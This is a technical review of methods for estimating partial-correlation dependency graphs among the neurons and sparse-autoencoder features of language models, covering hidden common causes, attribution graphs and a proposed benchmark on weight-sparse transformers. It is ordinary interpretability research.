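A large penalty helps a little, because it shrinks the link between the copies. With the original correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.99, the graphical lasso with a weight of 0.05 raises A's partial correlation with each copy from 0.05 to 0.12. Gslope with weights of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03 raises it to 0.14, because the heaviest weight falls on the edge between the copies. But with a million tokens, the weights are too small to make much difference. Merging the copies before estimating the graph works better. A's correlation with the average of B and B′ is 0.60, so merging restores the edge.

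### Dictionaries from different training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, and they differed only in their random initialisation. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in that run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. If about half of the features are stable in this sense, only about a quarter of all pairs contain two stable features.

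With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. At a similar number of active features, SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were much more consistent, with 81% of features stable and 0.3% unstable. But they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

Unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. They fired less often than stable ones and often responded to surface details such as word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their lower firing rate. Removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less.

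The unstable features were also more reproducible as a group than individually. They lay mostly in a lower-dimensional region of activation space that was similar in every run, but their directions within it differed between runs. Changing the directions can completely change the edges, just as the sum and difference of two uncorrelated inputs were correlated in an earlier example. An edge between two such features may therefore depend on the random initialisation, even though the covariance of the whole region stays the same.

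Researchers have tried to make dictionaries more consistent across training runs. Archetypal SAEs restrict each direction to a mixture of data points, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that they appear stable because every run starts from the same directions. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its method made dictionaries from separate runs more similar, starting early in training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Features chosen this way seem to be better nodes for a graph, and an edge is more credible if it reappears with a dictionary from a separate run.

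### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause affects two or more recorded variables but is missing from the data. In a language model, it could be a feature in an earlier layer or part of what the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was about 11% of the variance for the TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Later layers take the whole activation vector as input, so this remainder can affect several later features. Researchers can record it as x − x̂, the activation minus its reconstruction. It has only 768 coordinates in GPT-2, so adding them, or their largest principal components, as extra nodes would be computationally feasible.

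We can calculate exactly what leaving variables out does to Θ. Let K be the precision matrix of all the variables, with O for the recorded ones and H for the hidden ones. The precision matrix of the recorded variables alone is

Θ = K_OO − K_OH K_HH⁻¹ K_HO

The first term contains the edges that remain after we account for the hidden variables. The second contains what the hidden variables add, and its rank is at most the number of hidden variables. If we leave B out of the chain A–B–C, the first term has no edge between A and C, but every entry of the second is 0.9375²/2.125, or 0.41. The A–C entry of Θ is therefore −0.41, which gives the partial correlation of 0.36 found earlier. One hidden variable that affects 100 features in this way would add edges between all 4,950 pairs.

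In a larger example, Fan and colleagues used ten variables connected only through a hidden variable, whose correlations with them ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. The partial correlations between the ten variables ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 when they left the hidden variable out of the calculation, and were all zero when they included it.

### Separating hidden causes from edges

Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, estimate the two terms separately. Write K for the first term and L for the second. The method chooses the K and L that maximise

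log det(K − L) − tr(S(K − L)) − λ(γ‖K‖₁ + tr L)

where K − L must be positive definite and L must have no negative eigenvalues. ‖K‖₁ is an L1 penalty on the entries of K. The trace of L is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalising it sets many eigenvalues to zero and keeps the rank low. The nonzero off-diagonal entries of K are the estimated edges, and the rank of L estimates the number of hidden variables.

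Wainwright (2012), in *Discussion*, points out that a major challenge for this approach is that the split may not be unique. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that it is identifiable under two conditions:

- Each recorded variable has few edges once we account for the hidden variables. Otherwise, the method could mistake a densely connected group for the effect of a hidden variable.
- The effect of the hidden variables is spread over many recorded variables. Otherwise, the method could mistake it for edges.

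The chain without B violates the second condition because B affects only two recorded variables, so its effect looks the same in the data as an edge between them.

A rough calculation shows how strict the conditions are. If h hidden variables spread their effects as evenly as possible over p recorded ones, and no row of K has more than d nonzero entries, the conditions hold when d√(h/p) is below about 1/2. For 16,384 features and 100 hidden causes, this allows six nonzero entries per row, which are the diagonal and five edges. With ten hidden causes, it allows 19 edges per feature. The proof that the method recovers the signs of K and the rank of L in large samples needs stricter conditions, including one like the irrepresentability condition for the graphical lasso, and it does not bound the false discovery rate.

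The method also does not identify the individual hidden variables. Any invertible mixture of them gives the same L, so the data can show how many there are and which recorded variables they jointly affect, but not what each one represents.

*Improved Estimation and Interpretation of Correlations in Neural Circuits* tested the sparse-plus-low-rank model on recordings of 150 to 350 neurons at each of 27 sites in the visual cortex of mice. The model predicted new data better than a sparse model, a model with only hidden factors, or an estimate that shrinks all correlations towards zero. Its improvement was smallest over the shrinkage estimate, at 0.0016 nats per neuron and time bin, compared with 0.0059 over the sparse model.

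The edges were also consistent with what biologists know about the cortex. In the five sites with the most edges, neurons less than 25 micrometres apart horizontally were 3.2 times as likely to share a positive edge as those more than 150 micrometres apart. At an example site with 292 neurons, a graph made from the same number of strongest correlations contained only 28% of the method's edges.

But the method's separation of hidden causes from edges at that site is doubtful. It estimated 72 hidden variables and about 21 edges per neuron. Even if the hidden effects were perfectly spread out, d√(h/p) would be about 11, far above 1/2. The model may therefore predict activity well but assign some of the dependence to the wrong term.

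### Edges that come only from hidden factors

A simulation by Hejný and colleagues is a clear example of edges without direct interactions. To imitate share prices, they generated 300 variables from six hidden factors plus independent noise. They describe three groups of 100 variables, with each group depending on its own two factors. The covariance matrix is BᵀB + 0.15I, where B contains the effects of the factors. The effects printed in the paper do not quite match this description, because neighbouring groups share a factor. The numbers below follow the description.

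Each effect is 0.5, so two variables in the same group have a covariance of 0.5, a variance of 0.65 and a correlation of 0.77. For variables that all have the same correlation r with one another, the partial correlation of any two given the rest of a group of size g is

r / (1 + (g − 2)r)

It is about 0.01 in this simulation. The exact Θ therefore has 14,850 equally weak edges within the groups, although no variable affects any other. If we included the factors as variables, all these edges would disappear.

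These edges would also be hard to detect one at a time. With 1,000 Gaussian samples of 300 variables, the sampling error of a partial correlation would be about 0.04, four times the true value, and the heavy-tailed data in the simulation make it larger. Gslope and Tslope have an advantage because they can give equal entries the same estimate. But even a perfect estimate of this Θ would be misleading as a map of direct interactions.

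The sparse-plus-low-rank method suits these data much better, since there are no direct edges and each hidden effect is spread over 100 variables. However, it should find three hidden variables rather than six, because the two factors for each group affect all its variables equally. The data depend only on the sum of the two factors, so they can't be used to separate them.

### When recorded variables reveal the hidden cause

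The partial correlation was only 0.01 in this simulation because the other 98 variables in each group contain most of the information about the hidden factors. With only two variables per group, it would be 0.77. Recording more variables that depend on the same hidden cause therefore weakens the false edges between them.

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, give a more general bound. Conditional mutual information, written I(x_i; x_j | R), measures how much x_j tells us about x_i once we know the remaining variables R, and it is zero exactly when the two are conditionally independent. For a hidden variable Z, their bound is

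I(x_i; x_j | R) − I(x_i; x_j | Z, R) ≤ 2H(Z | R)

Here H(Z | R) is the entropy of Z given R, the uncertainty about Z that remains once we know the other recorded variables. If they determine Z completely, leaving Z out adds no dependence. The bound also holds when the dependence is nonlinear.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. By the chain rule for mutual information, the left side equals I(x_i; Z | R) − I(x_i; Z | x_j, R), which is at most H(Z | R). However, the bound requires a discrete hidden variable, such as the topic of a document. Rescaling a continuous variable changes its entropy without changing how it relates to other variables, so the inequality can fail.

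The bound is also loose. Suppose Z records whether a text is code or prose, and the other features always identify it with 99% confidence. The remaining entropy is 0.056 nats. Even without the factor of 2, the bound allows a false dependence as strong as a Gaussian partial correlation of 0.33. To guarantee a false dependence below 0.05 on the same scale, the features would need to be wrong only about once in 8,000 tokens.

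Zhang and Hashimoto tested the idea on words in sentences, where a shared topic can make unrelated words dependent. They used the language model BERT to estimate the dependence between each pair of words and joined the most dependent words into a tree. With conditional mutual information, 58.7% of the links matched the grammatical links chosen by linguists, compared with 33.9% for a simpler measure that ignored the rest of the sentence. But simply joining each word to the next matched 54.1%, so much of the agreement can be achieved without measuring dependence.

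For a large dictionary, broad causes such as language or topic may be a smaller problem than narrow ones. Many features respond to a text's topic, so the topic can be estimated from the recorded features, and a sparse-plus-low-rank model can capture much of its remaining effect. An unrecorded feature in an earlier layer that affects only two later features is harder to handle, because the other recorded features may contain little information about it and its effect looks the same as an edge between those two. Recording the earlier layer could remove this false edge, but it could also add edges between earlier features that affect the same later feature.

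## Dependency graphs built from language models, and how to test them

No published experiment appears to have run Gslope on a neural network's activations. The closest experiments regress each unit on the others with an ordinary lasso, which also estimates conditional dependence. Other researchers have built graphs from correlations or from the network's weights.

### Nodewise lasso on neurons and features

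An early example is a student project by Naik, Jain and Muis (2019), *Network Learning for Neural Model Interpretability*, on text classifiers with 32 hidden neurons. They regressed each neuron on the other 31 and joined two neurons if either one's regression selected the other. They considered using connected components as groups, but the graph often had only one, so they used a community-detection algorithm, which looks for groups with many edges inside them and few between them.

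One of the classifiers was given only one sentence from each pair and predicted whether that sentence contradicted the other. It could do better than chance because the people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "nobody". One group of neurons responded mainly to contradictions, and four of the five words that activated it most were negations. The graph therefore helped to detect a known flaw in the data. But the groups differed between training runs that started from different random weights.

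In 2026, one researcher applied nodewise lasso to a much larger set of variables, the 131,072 features of an SAE on layer 10 of Google's language model Gemma 2 27B. About 134 features were active per token. The procedure had four steps:

1. Record feature activations on random web text, with 200 activation samples per feature.
2. For each feature, find the features significantly correlated with it, and keep the most strongly correlated ones as candidates.
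3. Regress the feature on its candidates with the lasso, after trying a range of penalties.
4. Keep an edge only if the regressions for both features select it.

The researcher ran this on 30 random samples, then reran it on each sample after shuffling each feature's activations separately, to see how many edges arise by chance. The estimated false discovery rate (FDR) is the number of edges expected by chance divided by the number observed.

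| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges observed | Edges expected by chance | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

Chance could explain nearly all the edges that appeared only once, but few of those that appeared twice. A simpler calculation that spread chance edges evenly over all 8.6 billion pairs would have greatly underestimated how many appear twice, predicting about two where the shuffled runs produced 1,981. Chance edges evidently concentrate on certain features, and shuffling accounts for this because it keeps each feature's firing rate and range of activations.

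The researcher inspected only the 302 edges found in every sample, which joined 227 features. The largest component had 98 features and contained several communities, some of them incoherent. Most of the tiny components were near-duplicates, which tend to have very strong edges. A few components of intermediate size were easier to interpret:

- nine features for possessive pronouns and some of their contexts
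- nine for forms of "to be" with some description
- seven for "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb
- five for "has been", alone or before particular words

This is good evidence that some groups of SAE features depend on one another repeatably. However, the researcher warned that SAE activations are not Gaussian, that the graph depends on the initial screening by correlation, and that all the samples came from one dataset. The number of edges also depends heavily on the cutoff. Requiring an edge to appear in all 30 samples removes more than 99% of the edges found in at least two.

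None of these edges can be a direct interaction, because all the features come from one layer.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at ICML, uses a similar estimator on Gemma SAEs. It builds graphs from general web text and from biology text, and finds some structure common to both and some specific to each. Neither the similarity of the feature directions nor ordinary correlation explains the graphs well. If the partial-correlation graphs only reproduced the ordinary correlations, there would be no reason to estimate them.

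### What the shuffled data can test

Shuffling every feature separately makes them all independent of one another. The estimated FDR of 3.5% therefore covers only edges that could have appeared between completely unrelated features, and excludes false edges between features that are related through other features.

Suppose A and C each equal 0.6B₁ + 0.6B₂ plus independent noise, B₁ and B₂ are independent, and all four variables have variance 1. Given B₁ and B₂, A and C are independent, so the true graph has no edge between them. But even with the exact covariances, the nodewise lasso adds this edge at every penalty λ below 0.72.

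To see why for λ below 0.6, suppose the lasso predicts C from B₁ and B₂ only. It shrinks both coefficients from 0.6 to 0.6 − λ. The covariance between A and the prediction error is then

0.72 − 1.2(0.6 − λ) = 1.2λ

This is larger than λ, so the lasso also selects A. The regression for A selects C in the same way, so the edge meets the requirement that both regressions agree. With enough data, the edge would appear in nearly every sample and almost never in the shuffled data, and the FDR estimation method would classify it as a true discovery.

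The nodewise lasso does not always make this mistake. In the chain A–B–C, the corresponding covariance is 0.6λ, below the λ needed for A to enter the regression. The nodewise lasso therefore finds the right graph at every penalty below 0.6, whereas the graphical lasso adds a false edge at every penalty below 0.2.

A better control would shuffle only the part of A that the other features do not explain. To test the edge A–C, we would predict A from every candidate except C, shuffle the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. This version of A keeps its relation to B₁ and B₂, so the false edge appears in the control too. Each edge would need its own control, but with short candidate lists this seems feasible for 57,047 edges.

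This control would still not detect a common cause missing from the dictionary, which requires weights or an intervention.

### Graphs from ordinary correlation

Most graphs of language-model activity use simpler measures of association. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) linked features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 by their correlations over 10 million tokens and by other measures, such as the overlap between the sets of tokens on which they fire. *FNF* (2026) used independent component analysis, a standard method for analysing brain scans, to find networks of neurons that could be used to identify a model's family. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that clusters of SAE features that fire together were smaller and less common in wider SAEs. A graph may therefore change with the width of the SAE even if the language model stays the same.

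In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive tests of correlation graphs. They made a graph for each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens. Every neuron in a layer was a node, and the weight of each edge was the correlation between its two neurons. They then trained a probe, a second model, to predict from the graph how well the language model had predicted the text. They used about 10,000 texts per language model and tested the probe on a fifth of them.

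For GPT-2, a probe that used the graph explained 91% of the variance in prediction quality, compared with 39% for the same type of probe using the activations. Results for two other small models were similar. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of the edges, the graphs still explained more than 60% of the variance. The graphs also predicted the dates of artworks and the locations of places better than activations did.

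These results show that correlations contain information that individual activations lack, but the comparison favours the graph. A layer of GPT-2 has 768 neurons and 294,528 pairs of neurons, so the probe trained on the graph had hundreds of times as many distinct inputs as one trained on individual activations. A fairer baseline would include other large sets of statistics from the same activations. Even perfect prediction would not show that the edges are interactions, because texts on different topics could produce different correlations through the same weights.

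Zheng and colleagues also set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Zeroing the neurons with the strongest overall connections in the graph reduced accuracy by 45% to 70%. Zeroing those with the highest activations reduced it less, and zeroing random neurons reduced it by less than 1%.

So the graph can identify important neurons, but this doesn't show that its edges are right. A neuron could matter greatly to the output and be correlated with many others because they all respond to the same input, yet affect none of them. Testing an edge requires changing one of its two neurons and measuring the other.

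Replacing correlation with partial correlation would not be straightforward here. The largest model has 5,120 neurons per layer and each text has at most 1,024 tokens, so the sample covariance matrix never has an inverse. A penalised method such as Gslope could still estimate a graph, but with so few tokens the graph would depend strongly on the penalty.

### Graphs from weights and interventions

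Researchers who study circuits usually start from the network's computation. Anthropic (2025) describes first identifying interpretable features, then working out how they interact to produce the output. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) summarises an earlier method of this kind, sparse feature circuits, which joins SAE features in different layers by directed edges based on causal attribution. These circuits can explain how a model performs a narrow task.

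An attribution graph estimates how much each feature affects later ones on a particular input. For two neighbouring layers, Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the graph as

W = E J D

The columns of D are the directions of the earlier features. J contains the derivatives of the later layer's activations with respect to the earlier layer's, and E converts changes in those later activations into changes in the scores the SAE uses to select its features. W_ji is therefore the rate at which the score of later feature j changes as earlier feature i changes.

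An attribution graph follows the computation itself, so its edges are directed and it does not show an interaction where there is only a common cause. However, its edges describe only one input. A dependency graph summarises many inputs, but its edges have no direction and include indirect effects.

#### Interference weights

The obvious way to get a graph for all inputs is to multiply out the weights between every pair of features, which gives what are called virtual weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that a central obstacle to this approach is that many virtual weights are by-products of superposition. They call these interference weights and say that avoiding them was the main reason they turned to attribution graphs.

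The three features at 120 degrees to one another are a simple example. If the next layer reads the features along the same three directions, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own reader and −1/2 to each of the other two. Six of the nine virtual weights are therefore interference. When only one feature is active, a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the interference weights have no effect on the next layer's activations.

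A size cutoff would remove the interference weights in this example, but it may not work in a trained model. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured how individual virtual weights affected the training loss of a small transformer. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of sizes, so a cutoff could remove an important connection and keep a harmful one.

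Another note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, from 2026, combines weights with data by multiplying the virtual weight between two features by their co-activation, a measure of how often and how strongly they are active together. Ranking a feature's connections by this product helped distinguish features that looked similar, and modestly improved a language model's predictions of which features would be effective for steering on a given prompt.

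Weighting connections by co-activation could miss inhibition. If one feature reliably prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so a measure of joint activity would give their connection a weight of zero. Partial correlation can be negative, so it could in principle detect such a pair, but detecting exclusion between rare features takes a lot of data.

Combining a dependency graph with virtual weights could remove some of the errors in each. An edge due only to a common cause usually has no large virtual weight, and a virtual weight that never affects the activations should produce no dependence. But superposition makes nonzero virtual weights common, so some pairs with a common cause will have one by chance. Confirming an edge would still require an intervention.

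#### Interventions that change which features are active

Attribution graphs can also be wrong about SAE features, even for a single input. Li studied TopK SAEs, for which the usual attribution graph assumes that an intervention changes how strongly the selected features activate but not which features the SAE selects.

That assumption often fails. Li set one feature at a time to zero in five public pairs of SAEs on small language models. This changed the selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for about three quarters or more of the squared change in feature activations. A small change in a score can have a large effect because a feature that enters the selection jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff.

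For one pair of SAEs, the median error of the attribution graph was 0.74, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to the scores and then selects the top features again, which reduced the error to 0.12. But the margin graph was worse at predicting how the intervention affected the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that entered and left corresponded to a bigger change in the model's activations than had occurred.

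The problem is smaller with milder interventions and other SAEs. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. With a ReLU SAE, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change. Two researchers studying the same language model could therefore disagree about an edge because they used different interventions or types of SAE.

Effects on the output can be unstable too. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Changing the selected features affected the model's preferences more than changing random ones did, but it rarely corrected an answer. The direction of the effect also varied with question format and answer order, so a single intervention on a single prompt is weak evidence about an edge.

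### Regression tested on known circuits

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, the closest thing to a direct test of a dependency graph. The method uses the order of the layers by predicting each component from those computed before it, with an ordinary lasso penalty. This avoids edges that join two components only because both affect the same later component.

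Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, a set of small transformers built to contain known circuits. They compared it with two versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the output. The more accurate version, EAP-ig, averages gradients along a path between two inputs.

The table adds up their results for the 16 main synthetic circuits, which together contain 53 true edges. The counts are averages over three runs. Precision is the share of reported edges that are true, and recall is the share of true edges that the method reports. The last row shows the score for reporting no edges.

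| Method | Edges reported | True edges found | Precision | Recall | Mistakes per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 29.7 | 22.7 | 76% | 43% | 2.3 |
| EAP-ig | 35.3 | 26.7 | 75% | 50% | 2.2 |
| EAP | 31.0 | 17.3 | 56% | 33% | 3.1 |
| No edges | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 3.3 |

CircuitLasso's edges were about as reliable as EAP-ig's, but it found fewer of the true ones. Yin and colleagues report an average precision of 0.71 for CircuitLasso and 0.85 for EAP-ig, but these averages count precision as zero for circuits where a method found no edges. CircuitLasso averaged 16 seconds per task and EAP-ig 49. A nonlinear version was slightly more accurate but slower than both.

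Regression nearly matched a method that uses gradients, which is encouraging for methods that only observe activations. But the circuits are too small for a precise comparison. Twelve of the 16 have only two or three edges, so a method that reports no edges makes only one more mistake per circuit than CircuitLasso does. With about 30 reported edges, the margin of error on a precision of 76% is roughly 15 percentage points, even if we treat the edges as independent.

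The results on SAE features are harder to check. Yin and colleagues ran CircuitLasso on GPT-2's features for 8,551 sentences from a grammar test. One edge joined a feature for "hunger/thirst" in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They call the edge spurious and suggest that the two often occurred in the same sentences, as in "He said that himself was hungry." A test of these graphs needs to count such spurious edges.

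They also removed edges to see how the prediction changed, but only in the fitted linear model. That test shows which coefficients affect the regression's prediction, but not whether GPT-2 uses the same connections. In a separate test, they removed features in GPT-2 itself, and the CircuitLasso circuits did about as well as those from an intervention-based method.

### A test with known connections

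A decisive test of Gslope needs networks with many known connections and many known absences. Three types would be useful:

- **Compiled transformers**, whose weights come from a program written by a person, and the transformers in InterpBench. Their circuits are known, but most are small.
- **Weight-sparse transformers.** *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, trains transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero. Such a network learns its own circuits from data, but most possible connections are absent.
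- **Toy models of superposition.** Researchers choose the true features themselves, so they can measure how much damage an SAE does to the graph.

The weight-sparse transformer should be the main test. Suppose we record 2,000 of its units, a number Gslope can handle, on one token from each of a million documents. We would then have about two million pairs of units to classify.

#### Measuring the true interactions

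To identify true direct interactions, we would change the activation of the earlier unit in each pair by one standard deviation, hold all other recorded units at their original values, and measure the change in the later unit. Holding the other units fixed excludes effects that pass through them. A pair would count as a direct interaction if the average absolute change was at least, say, 0.05 standard deviations. A nonzero weight alone would not be enough, because the unit it leads to may always be switched off.

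One run of the model can measure how one change affects all later units. Changing each of 2,000 units once on each of 1,000 inputs therefore takes two million runs, which is practical for a small model. Li's results suggest repeating the measurement with smaller and larger changes, and rerunning the model each time instead of relying on derivatives.

Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer, so a unit active on one token can affect another unit several tokens later. A graph based on activations recorded on the same token may miss this interaction completely, however good the estimator is. The test should therefore score effects on the same token and on later tokens separately, and could add activations from earlier tokens as extra variables.

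#### Comparing the methods

The main comparison is between ordinary correlation, the graphical lasso and Gslope, and every method should use the same recordings. Inverting the sample covariance matrix without a penalty would show whether a penalty helps with so much data. A regression that uses the order of the layers would show how much Gslope loses by ignoring that order.

The comparison could also include the method in *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026), which aims to leave large partial correlations nearly unpenalised. Gslope instead penalises the strongest entries most. This difference could matter if strong edges are usually the real interactions.

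For a fair comparison, each method must report the same number of edges, which the simulations by Riccobello and colleagues did not ensure. We could compare the precision of each method's strongest 100, 1,000 and 5,000 edges. If the edges were independent, we would need roughly 290 per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% precision. The InterpBench results have only about a tenth as many.

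A separate run with the standard weights would test the error rates. We would compare Gslope's target error rate with the share of its edges that disappear when the sample is very large, and with the share that are not direct interactions. Gslope could meet its statistical target and still do badly on the second measure.

Evaluations should also score same-layer pairs separately from cross-layer pairs, because an analyst can discard same-layer edges from the architecture alone.

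#### Locating the errors

Running the test with 10,000, 100,000 and a million documents would show whether the errors come from too little data. If precision rises steadily with the number of documents, a better estimator might help. If it levels off at a low value for every method based on partial correlation, the remaining errors probably come from nonlinearity, hidden causes or shared targets, and changing the penalty is unlikely to fix them.

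We should also repeat the recordings on a different kind of text. Suppose an edge appears on news articles but not on source code. If the measured effect of one unit on the other is the same for both kinds of text, the change in the edge comes from the data. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* found both shared and corpus-specific structure, but we would need to intervene on the network to learn which parts correspond to interactions.

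We could use the toy models to measure the errors due to the dictionary by estimating one graph from the true features, one from SAE features and one from neurons, all on the same inputs. A drop in precision from the true-feature graph to the SAE-feature graph would be due to the SAE. The test should include SAEs of several widths, since Chanin and colleagues found more feature hedging in narrow ones.

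#### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

A method that works on a weight-sparse network might not work on an ordinary language model, where most units share many targets. A smaller experiment could test this. We would draw 500 edges at random from a graph of units in several layers of an ordinary model, another 500 from a correlation graph with the same number of edges, and 500 pairs with no edge in either graph. We would match the three sets for firing rate and distance between layers, then measure the direct effect for each of the 1,500 pairs without knowing which set it came from.

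Suppose 2% of the unconnected pairs, 10% of the correlation edges and 30% of the Gslope edges had a direct effect. The Gslope graph would still be a poor map of the computation, because most of its edges would have no direct effect. But a researcher looking for interactions would need about three tests on average to find one among the Gslope edges, compared with ten among the correlation edges and 50 among the unconnected pairs. If Gslope and correlation had the same success rate, there would be little reason to use Gslope for this purpose, since it takes more work.
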